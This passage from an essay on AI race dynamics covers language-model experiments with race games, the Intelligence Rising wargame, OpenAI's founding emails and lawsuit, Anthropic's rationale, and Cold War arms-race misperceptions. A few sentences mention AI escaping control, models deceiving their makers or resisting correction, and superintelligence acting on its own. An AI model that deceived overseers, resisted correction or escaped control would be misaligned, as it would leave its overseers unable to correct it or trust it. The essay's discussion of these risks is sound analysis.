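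People also used a wider range of strategies than the models. A computer search for common patterns found eleven, all of which people used. Three of them covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered nearly all of the Claude models' play. This is partly to be expected, because each model played a copy of itself under the same instructions, which is closer to watching one person play many times than to watching a population.

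Unlike the human experiment, this study varied the wording. Pham and colleagues gave models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from cautious to risk-loving. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These effects are enormous, but a language model usually treats such a description as an instruction. The result is therefore better evidence of how well models follow directions than of whether a hostile speech would frighten a rival.

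In a fairer test of framing, Pham and colleagues kept the rules fixed and presented them through eight different stories. The choices made under one story differed from those under a plain abstract version by as much as 34 points. But the test used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered questions about the game very poorly and updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time. The stories made a difference when P stood for safe development and Q for unsafe, but the effect vanished when the letters were swapped. A model that can't follow the race may be reacting to accidental features of the text, so this is poor evidence about how a competent player would interpret a story.

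These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in tests of how people respond to talk of a race, because a model could match the human average and still react to a rival in a completely different way. But if companies and governments start relying on AI agents for strategic advice, the agents' sensitivity to wording will matter whether or not it resembles ours.

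### When the losing side attacks

Players in these races could compete only by developing faster. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI, players can also attack each other. The game has four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. In each turn, the teams choose how to spend their research effort and take up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty, stealing a competitor's research or blockading Taiwan. They can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice.

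*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually raced. They told governments that safety was important, then often neglected it in private. In "quite a few" games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from completing an AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Some conflicts were cyber attacks and others were military, and in a few games the players used nuclear weapons.

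Good safety work wouldn't necessarily have prevented these attacks. In one typical case, China and the Chinese company Tencent try to halt an American project or steal the technology if it succeeds. Stealing it would make little sense if they feared only that the AI would escape control. They also fear what the United States would do with a working AI. Yudkowsky left this problem open when he treated the AI's goals as a higher priority than the conflict between projects.

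Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about war. They also concluded that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic states keep their autonomy. They became more willing to accept China winning the race if such an agreement was in place. But in the games, agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

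The players were unrepresentative of the public, and even more so of governments. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI risk. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes that risk very seriously. In at least ten games, possibly including some of those five, most players worked in AI development or governance. Their expertise probably made their decisions more informed, but it also means they had heard the standard stories about how an AI race might end. About three fifths of the in-person games were in Britain and none were in China, so the players' portrayals of Chinese leaders largely reflected Western ideas of how those leaders behave. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

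The rules also push players towards conflict. Each team has its own victory conditions, and military and cyber power can help it win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. They designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. The sequence of possible inventions leads towards a transformative AI that may give its owner a decisive advantage. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it intends to cheat, which players may reasonably take as a hint to consider cheating. The game ends soon after the AI arrives, so players don't have to live with the consequences of breaking a promise or ruining their country.

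The premises can't explain everything the players did. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to launch the AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the dangers well. This is at least weak evidence that understanding the danger may not be enough to make a project slow down. But a disaster in a game harms no one, and players who have spent hours building an AI may want to see what it does.

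The evidence also depends on the judgment of the three facilitators, who helped to design the game, decided the results of many actions and then wrote the paper. They regularly compared their experiences but filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Their general impressions could still be right, but nobody can use them to calculate how often a losing state attacks.

Intelligence Rising also has no comparison group. Every version presents AI development as something close to a race, so it can't show what the same players would have done if the facilitator had described a growing industry or a shared research programme. A controlled test would randomly assign groups to different opening descriptions, keep the rules the same, and have judges count the attacks and treaties without knowing which description each group had heard. In 2023 the organisers added a "policy tree", which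 sets out ways to govern advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of their analysis. Comparing randomly assigned groups with and without the policy tree could show whether players attack less when they are shown more alternatives.

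## What founders of AI companies did with the friendly AI argument

A few founders of AI companies have faced the choices that players of Intelligence Rising role-played, and a lawsuit has made many of their emails public. The emails are unusually good evidence on whether warnings about AI led more people to build it, because they contain the reasons the founders gave each other at the time, before they could revise their motives in retelling the story.

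### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced the technology investor Peter Thiel's early AI investments. Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, likewise says Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

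Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a February 2023 tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman had an obvious reason to taunt Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like him for the coming end of humanity. But he gained little by sharing the credit for his own company, and the other accounts support his claim about DeepMind's funding.

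Someone who learned about superintelligence from Yudkowsky could have come away excited rather than worried. Hagey notes that he first wanted to speed up the singularity (the point at which machines overtake human intelligence), and MIRI turned to safety only around 2003. An introduction to an investor would also have been useful to DeepMind whether or not its founders shared his fears. This fits the distinction that the commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* drew between the plan to build a friendly AI and the news that superintelligence was coming.

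### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders reasoned explicitly about a race. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their messages, beginning with one that Altman sent Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

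Yudkowsky had made the same argument in his 2001 reply to Bill Joy, that nobody can prevent AI, so what matters is who builds it. Altman's email mentions neither Yudkowsky nor friendly AI, and he could have reached the argument on his own. But a reader of the collection points out that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had both met him in 2015. Yudkowsky wrote about beating careless researchers in general, whereas Altman named a particular company to beat.

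A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", meaning the distributed future he thought safest. A foundation would own the technology. Although the plan was meant to spread power, five wealthy men (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the project was under way.

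Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted OpenAI to present itself as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning, whichever company did the work. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. The founders may have believed what they said, but they also used this cooperative language to recruit staff for a new competitor, so such language doesn't necessarily calm a race.

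In private they talked differently. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he told Musk that DeepMind was "planning to go to war over this". OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk wrote to the new staff that they were badly outgunned but had right on their side.

### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

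In February 2016, in an exchange about pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought DeepMind's victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. The following year, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the organization's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create one.

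This is the best-documented case of Hanson's 2008 warning that a project expecting to take over could look like an aggressor whatever its builders intended. Musk saw DeepMind that way and funded a rival. But the published emails contain no quote from Hassabis announcing such a plan, and readers of the collection could only guess why the founders worried about him in particular when Google owned DeepMind. More careful language from DeepMind might not have helped, because people who believe AGI will let its builder rule the world have reason to fear anyone who is ahead.

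The founders also feared what a person might do with an AI that worked. In Hanson's terms, they worried about project friendliness, and a proof that DeepMind's AI would follow instructions would only have increased that worry.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this distrust did lasting damage. According to Windows Central, he said that there had been a plan to use Google's lead to work on safeguards, and that the founding of OpenAI "torpedoed" it. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a second well-funded team can do harm just by shrinking the leader's lead, even if its members are careful. But the plan depended on Google using its lead for safety work, which a company answerable to shareholders might not have done.

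### From sharing research to raising billions

At first, fear of a dictatorship was a reason to give AI away. Musk's draft of the launch announcement promised to spread the technology as broadly as possible, so that no one would concentrate its power. Brockman told a fact checker at *Wired* that many AI agents of similar ability could restrain one bad actor.

Three weeks after the launch, someone sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander on the dangers of open AI. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right policy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". Brockman told *Wired*, more mildly, that giving research away might not always be best.

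Then the cost of competing rose. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips, and in June 2017 Sutskever estimated that a computing cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger to be competitive. In July he wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. In a timeline it published, OpenAI also gives 2017 as the year it discovered that it would need billions of dollars.

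Higher costs alone don't explain the change, because a laboratory that only wanted to study safety could have stayed small. OpenAI needed billions because it was trying to match Google, fearing what Google's AI researchers would do if they won. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete, it might be making things worse, since Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. Fear of Google winning had earlier been a reason to give research away, but it was now a reason to keep research private and raise money.

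In an email on 21 July 2017, Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plans for AI, predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. The two had discussed giving up the non-profit structure eight days earlier, so the Chinese threat strengthened a case they were already making.

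The founders disagreed about who would control the new structure. Musk wanted initial control of the company, and expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep control. In an email of 20 September 2017, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also reproduces, they told him it was a bad idea to build an organisation in which he could become a dictator, given OpenAI's purpose. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control sooner. Musk broke off the discussion nine minutes later. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this quarrel.

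The email's senders deserve some credit for being suspicious of their own side as well as of DeepMind. The email also shows that people who had joined forces to keep one man from controlling AGI couldn't agree that any of them should control it.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December, he put the company's chance of mattering at 0 per cent unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year. In March 2019, Altman announced a "capped-profit" company in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and the non-profit would own the rest. By October 2022, Altman had given the board another reason for openness. According to an email that Willison quotes, he said that releasing a small model for home computers would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

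### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. He asked the court to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court also dismissed his claim against Microsoft, an early investor.

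The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

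Both sides cited the race to explain their actions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman testified that Musk had left because he lost faith in OpenAI's prospects and, according to Quartz (2026), cited the 0 per cent email as proof. A defendant's account of its motives deserves some scepticism, but emails from 2017 and 2018, before anyone had sued, contain the same reasoning.

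The emails are a selection from court filings and OpenAI's own blog posts, with many passages blacked out. One reader of the collection suspects that people at this level discuss power by telephone. The emails can show that the founders used an argument with each other, but not that it moved them more than ambition did. In his first message, Altman was also asking Musk, who was very rich and feared AI, to support a project, so he would naturally have chosen reasons that appealed to Musk.

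### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was the "moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, the founders should make clear that they weren't willing to destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI followed this reasoning in the charter it published that April, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

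This promise is the opposite of a total tech war. A follower that has promised to help has less reason to fear the leader's victory, so the leader can be more careful. But OpenAI would decide which projects deserved help. In 2018 the leading project was DeepMind, whose head the founders had described as a possible dictator, so the rival that most needed reassurance might not have qualified. In the same charter where it promised to give way, OpenAI also insisted that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

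OpenAI has not clearly kept or withdrawn the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April 2026, leaves it out. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is a vaguer commitment and doesn't involve letting anyone else win. He also committed to being open about when and why the principles change, but gave no reason for this omission. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise included. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

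Even if the promise stands, it would be hard to invoke. It fits a situation where one careful project is clearly ahead, but several companies are now close together, and OpenAI can argue it is as near to AGI as any of them.

The fear behind the promise has outlasted it. Altman wrote on his blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, much like the ring Hanson imagined in 2008. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This resembles what he told Musk in 2015, except that people now share in the technology mainly as OpenAI's customers.

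### Anthropic's case for being at the front

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was sceptical of the friendly AI argument when he took part in a 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy, which Open Philanthropy transcribed. Holden Karnofsky, the funder who called the meeting, said he often talked with Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how bad that strategy seemed. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts that nobody fully understood, such as a learned system for recognising objects. Yudkowsky would accept a well-understood learning algorithm of that kind in a friendly AI, provided it didn't decide how the AI changed itself. Steinhardt thought that with enough technical work, people could add safety later in an AI's development, but Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about adding it to a finished design.

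Amodei later led research at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Claude's constitution explains why the company builds AI despite believing it may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others. Commercial success pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic also says it must be willing to give up that success if its mission requires it.

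The argument has the same form and the same weakness as Altman's in 2015. "If it is coming regardless" is partly a statement about what other companies will do, and each new company at the frontier gives the others another reason to hurry. Anthropic's entry helps only if its better conduct and its influence outweigh the competition it adds. Desmarais mentions that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic could refuse only because it had something the government wanted. But OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War the same month, so the refusal didn't keep the military from using AI.

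Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, offered some protection against being drawn into a race by committing the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

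If the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, that company does harm by pausing alone. But this reasoning applies whenever competition is close, which is when a commitment to pause would matter most. In Anthropic's favour, outsiders are better off knowing that a company won't pause alone than relying on a pledge it would break, and Anthropic can still join a pause that binds its rivals.

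Anthropic concedes in Claude's constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. People still disagree about whether Anthropic reduces that pressure or adds to it.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

The argument's influence shows most clearly in how the companies raised money and hired staff. DeepMind needed an investor who didn't think AGI was absurd. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and offered to cover whatever others didn't of a $1 billion launch pledge, largely because he was afraid of DeepMind. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year when one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook, and people seldom give up that much for an ordinary start-up.

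Each company also contributed to the founding of the next. Yudkowsky's contacts helped DeepMind, DeepMind's success under Google frightened the founders of OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. A small early influence could therefore have had a large effect. It is equally possible that other researchers with other investors would have started similar companies within a few years anyway.

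Companies were already investing heavily in AI for commercial reasons. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that one Google research group had around 100,000 graphics processors. Karpathy thought that Google accounted for about a third of all research in the field, and Brockman's notes on pay include a researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. None of this spending required anyone to believe in superintelligence. Sutskever thought that the basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old and had needed faster hardware. In 2017, researchers at Google rather than OpenAI published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

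So AI like today's would very likely have arrived eventually without the friendly AI argument, but the argument may have affected when. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from general release, and hurried out a competitor only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If OpenAI owed its existence to the argument, the argument probably made the public race start earlier, perhaps by a year or several. The founders' records aren't enough for a better estimate.

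A warning alone could have led Altman to campaign for regulation, and he did have a letter on the subject ready. He let the letter wait and started a laboratory because he believed that nobody could stop AI and that a better group should therefore build it first. OpenAI, at least, was founded partly because of the idea of a project that had to win. For DeepMind, Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and contacts may have been enough.

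These companies may have affected who leads the AI race as well as when it began. People who welcome the argument's influence usually have in mind that, without these companies, the leaders might have been firms that had never thought about catastrophic risk. People who regret it usually think instead that Google might have kept a long lead and had no need to hurry.

### Safety research from the same circles

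Discussion of friendly AI drew people into making AI safer as well as building it, and often the same people did both. In 2016, Amodei and Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others, including Paul Christiano, whose mathematical work for MIRI had come up at the 2013 meeting. The paper turned worries about badly chosen goals into research problems for ordinary machine learning.

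In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, worked with DeepMind researchers, including Legg, on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the AI to do more of what people preferred. Less than two years earlier, Altman had accused DeepMind of going to war over staff, so the companies' rivalry did not prevent them from cooperating on safety. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. This made the model safer but also much easier to sell, so research meant to make the AI race less dangerous probably also sped it up.

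This work, like the companies, should be judged by whether it would have happened without the friendly AI argument. Customers don't want an AI that ignores them, so commercial developers would presumably have found some way to make their models obedient. They had less reason to study whether a model might deceive its makers or resist correction, so research on those dangers probably owes more to the people who had been warning about them.

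In 2012, in the strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser listed open questions that included how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how to be sure that a friendly AI team would be altruistic, and which problems are safe to discuss, since research on AI risk might itself create risk. His examples of hazardous topics were decision theory, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate) and strategic questions such as government intervention. They didn't include the basic claim that whoever builds superintelligence will shape the future. DeepMind was already two years old by then, so it was too late to keep that claim from ambitious founders.

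## What governments did when they believed they were in a race

Twice in the twentieth century, the United States hurried to build a new weapon because its experts wrongly believed that a hostile dictatorship was ahead. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, has used the two cases to warn people who worry about AI that they could make the same mistake.

### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He changed his mind after German scientists split the uranium atom, because he feared what Hitler would do with a monopoly on atomic weapons. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

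The German government decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, six months before the Manhattan Project achieved its first chain reaction. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) argues that the American scientists were still right to go ahead in 1942, because they knew so little about the German programme.

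That defence doesn't cover the last year of the project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the bomb was almost finished and the United States was still at war with Japan. The first test took place two months later, and the United States used the bomb on Japan in August.

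General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had also played down signs that Germany had no serious programme. Joshua Rovner makes this point in a *Book Review Roundtable* on nuclear spying and finds Groves's behaviour understandable, since a false alarm would do little harm and missing a Nazi bomb could have been disastrous. But people who reason this way will start a project on weak evidence and then need near-certainty before they stop it. They also assume that the weapon itself does no harm if the alarm is false. Belfield thinks the fear of Hitler brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though this is a guess, because the Cold War might soon have given the United States another reason to build a bomb. The Soviet Union used stolen American secrets to build its own by 1949.

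The scientists' fear came from a German discovery and their knowledge of Hitler, and they expressed it in private letters, so public rhetoric played little part in any of this. But their belief that they were in a race persuaded people to build a weapon they would otherwise have opposed, much as fear of DeepMind later helped OpenAI recruit.

### The missile gap

Talk played a larger part in the second case. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had organised mass production of these missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, Parkinson and Potter's history of the episode for the CIA, describes papers from that year in which the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact. Americans began to fear that Soviet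 missiles could soon destroy their bombers on the ground.

The table compares the main American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers later analysis established. The first two estimates and the actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter, and the third estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
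|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The Bulletin article repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at RAND in those years, that a 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles. The September estimate was less precise, and the Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50, so officials had more room for doubt than the usual story suggests. The main estimate still showed no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, because the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs.

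In August 1959, a panel of industry and military experts convened by the CIA concluded that the Soviet missile programme was not a crash effort. The panel had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, but there had been only 25. A working group from several intelligence agencies later examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm none outside the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, and found no trace of such an effort. But American spy planes had left much of the country unphotographed, so anyone who believed the missiles existed could suppose they were in those areas.

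The military services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. In January 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles told senators that the Soviet programme was orderly rather than a crash effort. They questioned him so harshly that he ordered a new search for evidence. The Soviet Union shot down an American plane on one of the resulting spy flights. John F. Kennedy, one of the senators who had supported the Air Force's view, later campaigned for president on the missile gap.

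Satellite photographs eventually helped to settle the matter, as did Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who told his British and American contacts that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge missile programme that hardly existed. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to frighten a stronger rival into building faster, which is close to what critics of race talk fear. But the boasts were about hardware, and they worked because a real missile test and satellite had made them credible.

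Belfield estimates that the mistake brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems too high, because President Eisenhower had already made them a top national priority in 1955, two years before the scare. The American build-up also continued after the gap had disappeared. The false belief probably made the programme larger and more urgent, but it had plenty of other support. The Soviet threat was also real. The September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs also included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe.

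### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belfield chose these cases because the fears proved false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Restraint can also fail to reassure a rival. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

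Soviet missiles were hard to find in 1959, but satellites could later count them. Software is harder to check. The Bulletin article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to pursue something nobody can build. In other ways, AI is easier to observe than the Soviet missile force was. Companies sell their models, so anyone can test them, and the largest data centres are difficult to hide. But outsiders can't see how good the unreleased models are, or what a government would do with them.

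AI also has many uses besides war. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares it to electricity and the combustion engine, and expects many overlapping competitions rather than one between two countries. The atomic bomb had no commercial market in 1942, so without the fear of Hitler there might have been no project to build it. If American officials lost all fear of China, American companies would still compete with each other to develop AI. A mistaken belief about China can lead to faster AI development or fewer safeguards, but it is less likely to be the reason AI exists.

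The consequences of a false alarm also differ. The scientists at Los Alamos didn't expect their bomb to escape and act on its own. If a superintelligence might do that, racing against a nonexistent rival could be as dangerous as losing to a real one, and Rovner's defence of Groves doesn't apply.

### Harm from the talk and harm from the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they consider include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction is useful because a country can suffer some of these harms without having an opponent. For instance, a legislature might drop a safety law for fear of a foreign project that doesn't exist. Two governments could also race without saying so, in which case changing the language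 would do little good.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the race rhetoric partly reflected real events, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They suggested that researchers look for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration, though this is harder when the race rhetoric is partly true.

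Readers can also come away with a stronger impression of a race than the author intended. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) complained that people had overlooked half of what the US National Security Commission on AI recommended. The commission warned about China's progress, but it also called for official talks with China and Russia on AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command. Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to keep its military lead while cooperating, and asked what the finish line of an AI race was supposed to be.

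### How the race entered American policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws mainly on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues about how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. One of those colleagues wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the article and the paper aren't independent sources. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the think tanks the article describes.

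Companies quickly began citing the race to seek government money and oppose restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they called for more military spending on AI, and both won large government contracts.

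*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values and the rivalry with China, and that several senators later made the same connection. This sequence suggests that the witnesses had some influence. But senators help choose their witnesses, and many had worried about China for years before they thought about AI.

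Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long June 2024 essay, turned the friendly AI project into a national plan. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, and he thought the Chinese Communist Party would soon realise this. He therefore argued that the United States should spend a trillion dollars on chips and power plants to stay ahead. With a comfortable lead, it could slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

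*Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this reasoning, since a leader in its model can be more careful when its lead is larger. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Aschenbrenner had to assume much more. China would have to let the project finish without attacking it. It would then have to accept America's terms, or the United States would have to be able to disarm it without intolerable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to improve safety, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

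The United States tried negotiating from strength in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. It would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from this, including that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it makes one country's technological advantage permanent. An American offer to share superintelligence after winning the race to build it would face the same suspicion.

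Shortly after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He therefore profits if governments and companies follow his advice. He may also have invested that way because he believed what he wrote.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission took the Manhattan Project as a model, though Belfield treats it as a warning. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues instead that the project shows steady funding and talented people win races, and that China has understood this better than the United States. Two years after the commission's report, private companies still build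 the most advanced American AI.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". It opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and proposes to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from passing their own AI laws and buy more AI for the government. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry with China to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

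Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have since helped launch a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. The fund opposes candidates and policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI.

### Which decisions the talk changed

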